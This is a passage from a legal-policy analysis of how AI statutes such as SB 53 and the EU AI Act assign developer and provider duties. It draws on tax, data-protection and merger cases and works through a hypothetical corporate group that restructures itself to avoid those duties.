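*Summa Holdings* shows a different limit. The Benenson family owned an exporting business. Congress lets exporters pay commissions to a domestic international sales corporation (DISC), a company that pays no tax on them and need not do any work. In 2001 the family's two sons each put $3,500 into a Roth IRA, a retirement account that pays out tax-free, and each account bought half of a new DISC for $1,500. The business paid commissions to the DISC, and the money reached the accounts after a 33% tax. By 2008 each account held over $3 million, though the yearly limit on contributions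 was $5,000 and the sons earned too much to contribute anything.

The tax commissioner treated the payments as dividends to the main shareholders, followed by excessive contributions to the accounts. The Sixth Circuit rejected this in *Summa Holdings Inc. v. Commissioner* (2017). Judge Sutton accepted that courts should look at economic reality when deciding whether a word such as "income" or "reorganization" fits a transaction, and he cited *Gregory* as an example. But Congress had designed DISCs to be "all form and no substance", so a court had no reality to find behind the form. If Congress disliked the result, it could change the law. The First Circuit (2018) ruled the same way for the sons, and the Second Circuit did so for their parents in *Benenson v. Commissioner* (2018).

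Sutton borrowed a comparison from the law professor Joseph Isenbergh. A man who calls his dog a cow cannot collect a cow subsidy, because the statute is about cows. But a rich man who buys real cows only for the subsidy can collect it, even if the legislature would rather not have paid him.

By this standard, courts disregard a legal form when its label is false, as Averill's was. They respect the form when an independent party takes on real burdens, as Lyon did, or when the legislature gave the form its legal effect, as it did with DISCs. TrainCo falls between Averill and Lyon. It has real engineers and investors, but Parent appoints most of its board and can buy it back.

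When a developer lets a retailer sell its system under the retailer's brand, the label is accurate because the brand belongs to the retailer. An EU court would not follow American tax cases, but it would have the same difficulty finding an underlying reality that differs from the label.

A regulator should not count on courts to carry the doctrine over from tax law either. Sutton remarked that under any other title of the US Code, the family's compliance with the words of the statute would have settled the case. Other judges may take a broader view, but a legislator who wants a role to depend on substance should write that into the definition.

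### Controllers and processors

European data protection law already defines roles by what a firm does. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of using personal data, alone or jointly with others, while a processor only acts on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board (2020), which brings together the national regulators, calls these "functional concepts", meaning that a firm's role depends on what it actually does. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020), writing about a draft of the Board's guidelines, notes that contract terms often help to identify the controller but are not always decisive. A firm can be a controller even without access to the data.

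Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding for itself the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A similar clause in an AI statute could make a contractor a developer once it began deciding how a client's model should behave.

The best-known dispute about these roles concerned SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It stored every message for 124 days at two centres, one in the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury demanded data from the American centre, and SWIFT complied with 64 subpoenas. SWIFT maintained that it was only a messaging intermediary for the banks, which would have made it a processor.

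The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection regulators, concluded in *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) that SWIFT was a controller whatever its contracts with the banks said. SWIFT's managers set the form and content of payment orders, chose the security standards and the location of its data centres, and rewrote the contracts without needing the banks' consent. They had also negotiated with the US Treasury over access to the data and decided not to tell the banks. The Working Party held SWIFT mainly responsible, but found that the banks shared responsibility because some sat on SWIFT's board and all could choose other ways to send messages.

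Swift's *Global solution needed to balance data privacy concerns with security* strongly objects to the opinion. It says the Working Party turned down repeated requests for a meeting, and warns of far-reaching consequences for other companies that provide global information services. The opinion also shows that, under a functional definition, a firm and even its regulators can misjudge the firm's role for years, and the firm may learn of the mistake only when someone investigates. Some national regulators had relied on Swift's description of itself when they authorised banks to use the service. A drafter can reduce the risk of such mistakes by listing the decisions that determine a firm's role and letting firms ask the regulator for a ruling in advance.

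A later case is closer to Parent's position, because it concerned a body that had ordered a product. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Lithuania's public health centre engaged a company to build a contact-tracing app that the centre planned to acquire. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU's Advocate General Issues Opinion on Concept of Controller* (2023), the app appeared in app stores naming both the company and the centre as controllers, though the centre had never officially approved it. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a body in this position can be a controller if it took part in deciding the purposes and means. On the European Law Blog's (2024) interpretation, the judgment places duties on whoever commissions an AI tool, unless they object to its release. On the same approach, Parent would be responsible for a model it had ordered and helped to specify, even if none of its staff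 had trained it.

### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The start-up had built its own models and a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise not to sue over the hiring. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024) puts the deal at $650 million. Microsoft did not buy the company, which carried on under a new chief executive.

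The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) still examined the deal as a merger. British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA therefore considered whether Inflection's activities had moved to Microsoft, regardless of which legal entity had changed hands. It reasoned that the team was the core of the business because models and chatbots go out of date quickly without the people who develop them. The team had continued its consumer AI work at Microsoft. The CMA found that the staff and their know-how would have been enough to count as an enterprise even without the licence.

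Microsoft objected that each employee had chosen to resign and that the deal did not depend on a minimum number of them accepting. Inflection still owned its products and could license its technology to anyone. The recruits were working on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, so in Microsoft's view it had hired people on the open market, as any employer may. The CMA replied that hiring people one by one on the open market would not have given Microsoft a team with established projects, shared know-how and its own ways of working.

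The firms also gave commercial reasons for the structure. Microsoft said it would have gained no material synergies from buying Inflection outright, since it already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA also heard that Inflection had faced challenges in developing Pi and its models. The deal let the departing team keep building consumer AI with Microsoft's money, while the rest of the company turned to business customers. The CMA found that internal documents supported Microsoft's account "to an extent" but pointed to some additional motives, which the published decision omits. Overall, it judged the evidence broadly consistent with the firms' main reasons.

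In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared Microsoft's deal to hire Inflection's staff because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The statute defines an enterprise by its activities, so the CMA could claim the power to review the deal without showing that the firms had chosen its form to avoid a merger review. The definition therefore covered a kind of hiring that, according to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not previously considered in practice.

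Even a broad definition has limits. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* reports that after 15 months the CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Merger law applies to changes in control, and the CMA did not find that the influence Microsoft had held over OpenAI since 2019 had grown into control.

Under SB 53, a deal like Inflection's could separate a developer's duties from the people able to perform them. If a company hired most of a frontier developer's engineers and licensed its model, the duties would stay with the original developer, because the hiring company would not have trained the model.

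### Choosing the trigger for an AI role

A legislator can attach the developer's role to several different activities. The table compares six, using the example group.

| Trigger | Who meets it in the group | Can the group shift it cheaply? | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | TrainCo and TuneCo | Yes. The split costs $4 million plus $2 million a year | A contractor that trains to order may have no say over the product |
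| Ordering the training | Parent, if its managers planned the runs | No, though it can hide its part by having TrainCo's board approve the plan | A customer that orders a small custom model may know little about it |
| Releasing the model | Parent | Yes, if another company in the group makes the sales | It misses models that a firm uses only internally |
| Branding the product | Parent | Yes. A customer can sell it under the customer's name | A retailer with its name on the box cannot repair the model |
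| Controlling the weights | Whichever company can grant or refuse access | Partly. Moving the files is easy, but giving up the power over access is not | Nobody controls weights that anyone can download |
| Deciding on safeguards | Parent, which decides what to sell and can overrule TuneCo | No. Parent would have to let an outsider decide how its product behaves | Outsiders cannot easily see who decides |

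Ordering the training and deciding on safeguards are the hardest activities to shift, because Parent cannot give them up without losing control of its own product. They are also harder for a regulator to prove than whose name is on a product. A law can make proof easier by requiring firms to keep the budgets, contracts for computing power and written specifications that a large training run needs.

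If a firm becomes responsible by deciding on safeguards, it also has a reason to avoid those decisions. The definition should therefore cover any firm with the power to make them, whether or not it uses that power.

Whether a definition joins its triggers with "and" or "or" matters as much as which triggers it uses. The AI Act's definition of a provider joins development, marketing and use of the firm's own name with "and", so a firm can escape it by making whichever change is cheapest. Under a definition that uses "or", the firm must change every trigger and bear the combined cost.

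Suppose that, over three years, the duties would cost the group $18 million, while changing the brand would cost $1 million, splitting the training $10 million and handing the decisions on safeguards to an outsider $20 million. If the definition joins the three criteria with "and", the group can escape the duties by changing only the brand, for $1 million. If it joins them with "or", the group would have to make all three changes, for $31 million, so complying would be cheaper.

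The disadvantage of "or" is that several firms may become developers of the same model and repeat each other's work. The SWIFT opinion suggests a way round this, because the Working Party held that joint responsibility need not be equal. A statute could give the main duties to the firm with power over safeguards, and require the others to supply information and keep records. A definition along these lines might read:

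> A developer is any person that trains a covered model, has another person train it, or has the power to decide whether it is released or used and with what safeguards.

Parent would be a developer under this definition. The definition would not settle whether the model is covered, which depends on whether the law adds TrainCo's computing to TuneCo's.

### Models that a firm uses only internally

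California's definition covers a company that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The second phrase makes the duties start when a run begins, so a company cannot avoid them by leaving a run unfinished. It might also cover a company that causes another to start a run, which would help against Parent. But SB 53 does not define "initiated", and the same definition refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use. That suggests it means the company running the computers, so a drafter who wants to cover a company that orders a run should say so explicitly.

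Training a model triggers a California developer's duties, so the developer has them even if it never sells the model. A large developer's duties also cover the risks of internal use. Some of the harms that worry legislators can occur without customers. An outsider could steal the weights, or a model that writes the company's own code could escape the company's control.

In the EU, a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the Union market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, if a company builds its own model into a system that it sells or puts into service, the model also counts as being on the market. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

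The exclusion matters to a lab that keeps its strongest model for itself. Suppose the lab uses that model to train a smaller one by distillation and sells only the smaller one. The regulator could argue that the stronger model was essential to supplying the product. The lab could reply that no customer ever used the stronger model and that distillation is part of development, which the Act exempts before a model goes on the market. The rule is stricter for AI systems, because a company can be the provider of a system it builds only for its own use.

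The EU has good reasons to start developers' duties at release. Release gives it a clear claim to regulate foreign labs, whereas a training run in Texas has little connection to the EU if the model never reaches European customers. Waiting for release also spares developers paperwork on experiments they later abandon. But it doesn't cover the period when only the lab is using a dangerous model. A legislator could cover that period by imposing some duties, such as security and incident reporting, when a large training run begins or when the developer first uses the model in its own work. Duties that concern customers, such as instructions for use, could still wait for release.

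### What counts as a system's purpose

A functional definition can apply to products as well as firms. The AI Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's documents. A provider might therefore try to avoid the obligations for high-risk systems by advertising a system for every kind of office work while its terms of service forbid using it to select job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

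The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this much harder. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the system's overall presentation, examples or positioning promote those uses. The provider must state any limits clearly and consistently in all its materials.

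The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar. Many providers of general-purpose AI advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which touch the Act's high-risk areas. According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), foreseeable misuse does not by itself become part of a system's intended purpose, a limit that favours providers.

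The Commission issued the draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026, and any adopted version may differ. Even if adopted, they would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A legislator who wants the rule to be secure should put it in the statute.

Paragraph 12 still relies mostly on what the provider publishes. A provider could remove every mention of recruitment from its website, forbid that use in every document and keep selling to recruitment agencies that it knows will ignore the ban. To cover this, a drafter could add uses that the provider knows about and continues to profit from. The regulator would then need the provider's sales records and support requests as well as its advertising.

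## Allocating duties when a model or system changes hands

A definition can identify the provider on the day a system goes on sale, but another firm may later sell the system under its own name, retrain it or use it for a purpose the developer never planned. The law then has to move the provider's duties, leave them where they are or divide them. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act moves the duties to the new firm. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines say that the original provider remains a provider and that a firm making large changes to the model takes on duties for those changes.

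### How a firm becomes the provider of another firm's system

The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three acts that turn a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifying such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk;
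- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider takes on all the provider's duties, and the firm that first marketed the system "shall no longer be considered to be a provider of that specific AI system". This releases the first firm only for the system that changed. If a retailer rebrands a developer's recruitment tool, the developer is still the provider of the copies it sells under its own name.

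Releasing the original provider from its duties makes sense when another organisation has taken control of the system. If a university turns a general chatbot into an exam marker, the chatbot's developer did not choose that use, may never hear of it and cannot test for it. But Article 25 of the EU AI Act releases the original provider even when it keeps control. If a developer lets a small agency put its name on a recruitment tool, the agency becomes the provider of its version, even if it employs no engineers and the developer still runs the tool.

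The duties may also shrink when a system passes to a smaller firm. The July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let small and medium-sized firms submit simplified technical documentation and run a simpler quality management system. These concessions suit small developers with small products, but they also help a small firm that has put its name on a large developer's product.

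The rebranding rule leaves room for contracts that allocate the duties differently, which can save a lot of work. Suppose Parent sells a recruitment tool to twenty agencies, and each puts its own name on it. If every agency assessed the tool from scratch at €400,000, the highest estimate that Yew and colleagues cite, they would spend €8 million in total. Parent could assess it once for €400,000. But if Parent has more bargaining power, it has little reason to sign such a contract unless the agencies pay for it. In March 2026 the German AI association KIBV (2026) urged legislators to stop contracts from shifting compliance duties onto smaller providers, but the legislators left the clause on contracts unchanged. Article 25 does not make clear whether such a contract binds a regulator or only the firms that signed it.

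### What the original provider must hand over

A provider that loses its role must still cooperate closely with its successor. Since the 2026 amendments, this duty expressly includes, where relevant,

- technical documentation good enough for the new provider to assess whether it complies;
- information about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails;
- targeted technical access, for example for testing.

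The amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed on in March, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. For the twenty agencies, these documents could matter more than the transfer. If they cut each agency's cost to a tenth, the total would fall from €8 million to €800,000.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires firms that supply a high-risk system's provider, but were never the system's provider, to make a written agreement with the provider on the information, access and help it needs. This applies to suppliers of models, tools and services, and probably to a developer that builds a system to order for a retailer. In that case the Act's definition makes the retailer the provider from the start. The paragraph exempts tools and components published under a free and open-source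 licence, but not general-purpose models.

Both duties are limited, because the original provider can invoke trade secrets and owes only "reasonably expected" access. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests that a supplier could show its most sensitive records to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of to its customer. Article 25(4) gives no clear basis for showing them to a regulator instead, because the supplier owes the information to the system's provider. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project, and Microsoft at least is a large supplier of AI, so his proposals to narrow suppliers' duties deserve particular scrutiny.

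A more basic problem is that the firms may not know that the role has moved. A companion paper, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), notes that the Act does not appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The customer may not realise that it has become a provider either, in which case no firm would be carrying out the provider's duties. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the original provider responsible until the new one has notified both it and the regulator. The original provider would then have a reason to check what its customers were doing.

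### The exception for a provider that rules out high-risk use

Article 25(2) does not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The exception protects firms that sell ordinary software. Without it, the maker of a note-taking app might have to prepare technical files in case a customer used the app to assess job applicants.

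The exception also gives developers an easy way to avoid the duty to cooperate. Suppose a developer sells a general assistant and adds one sentence to its terms of use forbidding high-risk uses. A recruitment agency builds a CV filter on the assistant anyway and becomes the filter's provider. The agency must now assess the filter without the developer's documentation, list of known failures or special access for testing, while the developer still collects fees. If every large developer added the same sentence, small firms could buy the technology but would struggle to show that their products complied.

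The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would help only if the developer's own advertising contradicted its terms.

Schnurr notes that the Act does not specify where a provider relying on the exception must state the restriction, or whether the provider must also add technical safeguards to enforce it. Schnurr also notes that Article 25(4) has no matching exception, so a developer that has ruled out high-risk use might still have to make a written agreement with the agency as its supplier.

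He answers that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use, but not through "superficial declarations". A declaration should not release a supplier if it has a contract concerning the high-risk system and the supplier's marketing or other circumstances show that it knew of and accepted the use. This test is sensible because it depends on what the supplier knew and did.

Schnurr would also limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. His example is an AI agent that calls a search engine while it runs. The search company does not know that it is helping to rank job applicants and could not reasonably be expected to negotiate an agreement. But this limit would let Parent avoid the duty by selling through a reseller, because it would then have no direct contract with the agency. Schnurr expects each supplier to pass requests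 for information up the chain under its own contracts, but he accepts that Article 25(4) largely does not address those contracts. A drafter could keep the limit and add that it does not protect a supplier that knows about the high-risk use.

The wording has another flaw. The exception disapplies the whole of paragraph 2, which also contains the sentence releasing the original provider. Read literally, a developer that rules out high-risk use is excused from cooperating but never released. The legislators probably did not intend this, because the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documents. A drafter who borrows the exception should attach it to the duty to cooperate and make it conditional:

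An earlier provider need not cooperate if it has clearly ruled out high-risk use, takes reasonable steps to prevent it, and does not know that the new provider is using the system that way.

Under this version, a developer that learned of the CV filter would have to cut the agency off or hand over the documents.

### When a modification is substantial

Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so whether one is needed depends on what the provider recorded in the original.

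Vendors have what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how many possible changes their assessment covers. If it covers many, customers can make those changes without becoming providers, and the vendor keeps its duties. If it covers few, a customer's ordinary adjustments may count as substantial, which makes the customer the provider and releases the vendor from its duties. A vendor that wants to shed duties can therefore keep its assessment narrow and its product easy to alter.

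Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. He then describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify, and the table gives the main argument on each side.

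| Change | Who makes it | Why it may be substantial | Why it may be routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool for every job that the retailer advertises | Retailer | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs | It still ranks outside applicants, with the same data and functions |
| Retrain it regularly on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | Its accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The new data are of the same kind |
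| Change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied these settings, and the code and training data stay the same |
| Replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version | Vendor | The tool's accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for such updates |

A compute threshold would not settle any of these cases. Adjusting the scoring weights takes almost no computing, yet it could change who gets an interview more than retraining would. Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish general criteria and lists of changes that do and do not count, as European regulators have done for software in medical devices. These lists would help honest firms, but a firm trying to avoid its duties could pick a change from the safe list that had the effect it wanted.

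He also proposes that regulators periodically check whether a series of small updates, none substantial alone, adds up to a substantial modification. He notes that this would add to firms' compliance costs.

It can also be hard to judge whether a company has changed a system's purpose. If a company uses a general-purpose system to build a tool that filters CVs, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it makes no technical changes to the system. Schnurr contrasts this with a company that buys the same system as an assistant for all its staff. People in HR begin to summarise CVs with it, and some ask it to compare candidates. Because nobody has decided to use AI for recruitment, it is unclear whether the company has changed the system's purpose. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers, while a high one would let a firm get much of the benefit of a recruitment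 tool by buying general licences and leaving HR staff to find that use themselves. An employer's written instructions, training sessions and shared prompts would help show whether the use was unplanned.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

For models, the Commission uses a number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a firm that modifies another firm's model as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether

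compute used for the modification ÷ compute used to train the original model > 1/3.

Like the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, these are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission chose a ratio because training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size times the amount of training data. Training a large model on a given set of new examples therefore takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed compute threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

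A firm that crosses the threshold becomes the provider of the modified model, but its ordinary duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training-content summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, which the guidelines do not limit to the modification.

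TuneCo used 0.25×10^26 FLOP to modify a base model that took 0.8×10^26, or 31% of the original compute. This is just below the one-third threshold, which TuneCo would have reached at about 0.267×10^26. Had it used 0.4×10^26, or 50%, it would have gone from having no duties as a model provider to having those for a model with systemic risk. Such a jump gives firms a reason to stop just short of the threshold, as French firms did at 49 employees.

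In this example, however, the 31% does not help the group, because the one-third rule applies only to a firm that is separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. Parent has the model developed and sells it under its own name, so the Commission would treat Parent as the provider of the whole model, and any further training TuneCo does on Parent's behalf as part of the same model's lifecycle. The outcome could change if TrainCo released the base model in the EU under its own name, and TuneCo modified it and sold the modified model independently. When it is unclear who is modifying a model, the Commission considers who controls the weights, among other things.

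If TuneCo really were independent, TrainCo would have duties for the base model, but no firm would have a model provider's duties for TuneCo's changes. TuneCo used 2.5×10^25 FLOP to make those changes, two and a half times the amount at which the Act presumes that a whole model poses systemic risk. Because the test is a ratio, a modifier can do more training without becoming a provider when the original model is larger.

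The guidelines also set a fallback limit for a modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. TuneCo's modification is 7.5 times the limit for a model with systemic risk, so TuneCo avoids the provider's duties only because it knows how much compute TrainCo used. An unrelated firm that made the same change to a model whose compute it could not find out or estimate would be a provider.

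Compute is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes. With a tiny fraction of the original compute, a firm could train a model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons. The one-third rule is only an indicator, so the Commission could try to show that such a change significantly altered the model's systemic risk, but the firm would cite the low compute ratio in its defense. The Commission currently expects few modifications to reach the threshold and says its approach may change. A drafter could add a second trigger for any modification that removes or weakens safeguards, however little compute it uses.

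### Developers that exclude the EU market

Suppose an American developer sells its model to a company in Brazil, which builds a chatbot on it and sells the chatbot in Germany. The Act does not make clear whether the developer has put its model on the EU market. Under the guidelines, the model enters the EU market when the chatbot does, and the developer is the model's provider.

The developer can prevent this by excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the EU. If the Brazilian company still sells the chatbot in the EU, it becomes the provider of both the model and the chatbot.

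This is fair to a developer that wants to stay out of the EU, since the Brazilian company chose to bring the model there. But the Brazilian company would have to document a training run it never saw and summarise data it doesn't have. Unlike a modifier, it cannot limit this work to its own changes. The guidelines give it no right to the developer's records, so it would probably break the law unless the developer chose to help.

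A developer could exploit this by putting the exclusion in its licence, then ignoring a customer's European sales while charging for every question German users ask. The guidelines require a clear exclusion, but they do not cover a developer that knows its customer is breaching it. A legislator could cancel the exclusion if the developer knows of the EU sales and keeps supplying the customer, or if the two companies are under common control. The second condition would stop Parent from excluding the EU in one contract and selling there through a subsidiary.

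### Moving the duties, sharing them or setting a minimum

A legislator can move the duties to the new firm, impose them on both firms, or give every firm in the supply chain a small set of its own. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on how the Act divides duties along the chain, builds on four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These principles often favor assigning duties to different firms. When an agency rebrands a hosted recruitment tool, the agency can best foresee how its clients will use it, the developer controls it and can repair it, and both benefit.

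Moving the duties gives the regulator one firm to deal with and spares firms from duplicating work. It also lets a developer sell a general product without answering for everything its customers do with it. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, an earlier CERRE paper, accept that it can be useful to make one firm mainly responsible before a system goes on sale. But a developer gains by passing its duties to whichever customer is least able to perform them.

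If both firms hold the duties, that gain disappears. Parent would still have to ensure the recruitment tool was safe, so it would choose its agencies carefully. The regulator could pursue whichever firm had the money and the engineers. But a developer that serves thousands of customers over the internet may be unable to see what each one does. Schnurr warns that suppliers who find their duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to sell for high-risk uses, including some of the most valuable, such as medical treatment.

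Shared duties would fall hardest on small firms and open-source authors. A three-person company could be held responsible for changes that a multinational made to the smaller company's product. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download has no contract with the people who modify it, often no income from it, and no way to correct their copies. Full joint responsibility would give such authors a strong reason to stop publishing.

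Meyers and colleagues argue that AI products now combine many models and services, so the Act's chain of model provider, system provider and deployer no longer matches how firms build them. They think rigid roles become counterproductive once a system is on sale and harms begin to appear, because firms can blame one another. They would therefore give every firm a minimum set of duties, including sharing the information that others need to meet their own duties and resolve incidents.

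Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its vendor makes it more accurate for elderly patients with an update that stays within the limits of its original assessment. Another system uses the risk score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. Its vendor tested it with the old scores, so it may now miss patients it should catch. No firm has made a substantial modification, so no duty has moved. Requiring the first vendor to announce such updates to firms that rely on its scores would help more than changing any firm's role.

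Meyers and colleagues also identify a gap that a minimum set of duties could fill. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor their models after release comparable to the duties on riskier models. The Act also does not require these providers and the firms that build on their models to tell each other about serious incidents.

CERRE bases its argument on an analysis of the law and the market, and does not measure how often rigid roles have delayed a repair. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to AI models, supported the project. CERRE makes a stronger case for sharing information than for loosening roles in general, since somebody still has to assess a high-risk system before it goes on sale. A minimum can add to the main provider's duties but cannot replace them.

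The duty can also be light. An open-source author could meet it by publishing a page that states what the model is for, which version the page covers and how the model is known to fail. Schnurr favours public disclosure for this general kind of information because it saves suppliers from answering the same questions repeatedly. A company that charges for its model could reasonably owe more, such as a contact point and prompt warnings about serious incidents.

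The heavier duties should depend on what the original provider has kept. A clause might read:

A firm that becomes the provider of a system takes on the provider's duties for it. The earlier provider keeps the duties to monitor, correct and secure the system as long as it, or a company it controls, hosts or can change the system.

If an agency put its name on Parent's recruitment tool but Parent still ran it, the agency would have to assess the tool and instruct its clients, and Parent would have to monitor the tool for faults and fix them. If Parent sold the whole product line, including its engineers and weights, its only remaining duty would be to hand over its records. The second sentence would not apply to open-source authors, because they could not change other people's copies.

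Parent could not escape its duties by moving the hosting to TuneCo, which it owns outright. Moving it to TrainCo would be harder to catch, because Parent owns only 45% of TrainCo and would deny controlling it.

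## Adding up affiliates, compute and components

Parent owns less than half of TrainCo's shares, so it can deny controlling the company. Whether this works depends on how the law defines affiliates.

An aggregation rule counts related companies, training runs or components together before comparing them with a threshold. If the town with the fire-exit rule counted all the seats that one owner has in a building, the two 30-seat restaurants would have 60 seats between them and would need the second exit. The inspector would not have to show why the owner set up two companies. But the drafter must describe in advance which things count together, and a firm can then arrange its affairs to fall just outside the description.

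### Ownership tests and control tests

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted an ownership test for export controls in September 2025. The bureau restricts exports to foreign firms on its lists, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year* (2025) describes a loophole that let foreign companies avoid the restrictions. The new rule extended them to any company in which listed firms own 50% or more, "individually or in aggregate", according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). A joint venture in which two listed firms each own 25% would therefore face the restrictions. The Treasury Department has long used the same threshold in its economic sanctions.

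The export rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025, which the White House presented as part of an agreement with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. A more recent rule from the bureau does not use percentages. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to certain companies, including any whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. An AI law that borrowed this test would have to settle whether a 45% shareholder that appoints most of the board counts as a parent.

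Section 7874 of the US tax code uses ownership differently, to target American companies that move their legal home abroad, usually by putting a foreign company at the top of the group. If the American company's former shareholders end up with at least 80% of the foreign company, the US taxes the foreign company as an American one. Between 60% and 80%, the US accepts the move but withholds some of the tax benefits. Neither rule applies if the group has substantial business activities in its new home, which Treasury regulations define as at least 25% of its employees, assets and income.

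Section 7874 tests whether the same people own the business before and after the move. Legislators writing AI rules could use the same idea against spin-offs. Suppose Parent gave all of TrainCo's shares to its own shareholders. Neither company would own any of the other, and if no shareholder had a controlling stake, nobody would control both. A test of continuing ownership would still link them. The business-activity exception would work less well here, because TrainCo has real engineers and could qualify for it while Parent kept choosing what TrainCo trains.

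The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a control test. It counts control that runs "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", so control through a chain of holding companies still counts. The bill sets no percentage and does not define control. Its wording closely follows US securities regulations, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. A court might well borrow that definition. Under it, Parent would probably have control because it appoints most of TrainCo's board, although its 45% is below both the 50% threshold in the export rule and the 60% threshold in section 7874.

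The table shows which tests would link Parent and TrainCo if Parent changed the arrangement.

| Arrangement | 50% ownership test | Control test | 80% continuing-ownership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent owns 45% and appoints most of the board | Not linked | Linked | Not linked |
| Parent owns 45% and keeps its option, but investors appoint the board | Not linked, unless options count as shares | Unclear | Not linked |
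| Parent gives all the shares to its own shareholders | Not linked | Not linked, unless one shareholder controls both | Linked |
| Parent owns 55% but has no votes and no say | Linked | Not linked | Not linked |

Several US tax rules treat a person who holds an option to buy shares as already owning them. If an AI law did the same, Parent's option to buy back TrainCo would immediately put its ownership stake above 50%.

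Firms can apply an ownership test themselves, but they can also escape it by selling a few shares. A control test is harder to escape but slower to apply. The UK's competition authority took 15 months to assess Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. A drafter could combine the two by presuming control at 25% of the shares unless the firm shows that it has no say over training or release. Parent would then have to produce its records on TrainCo, so the regulator would not have to search for them. Below 25%, the regulator could still try to prove control.

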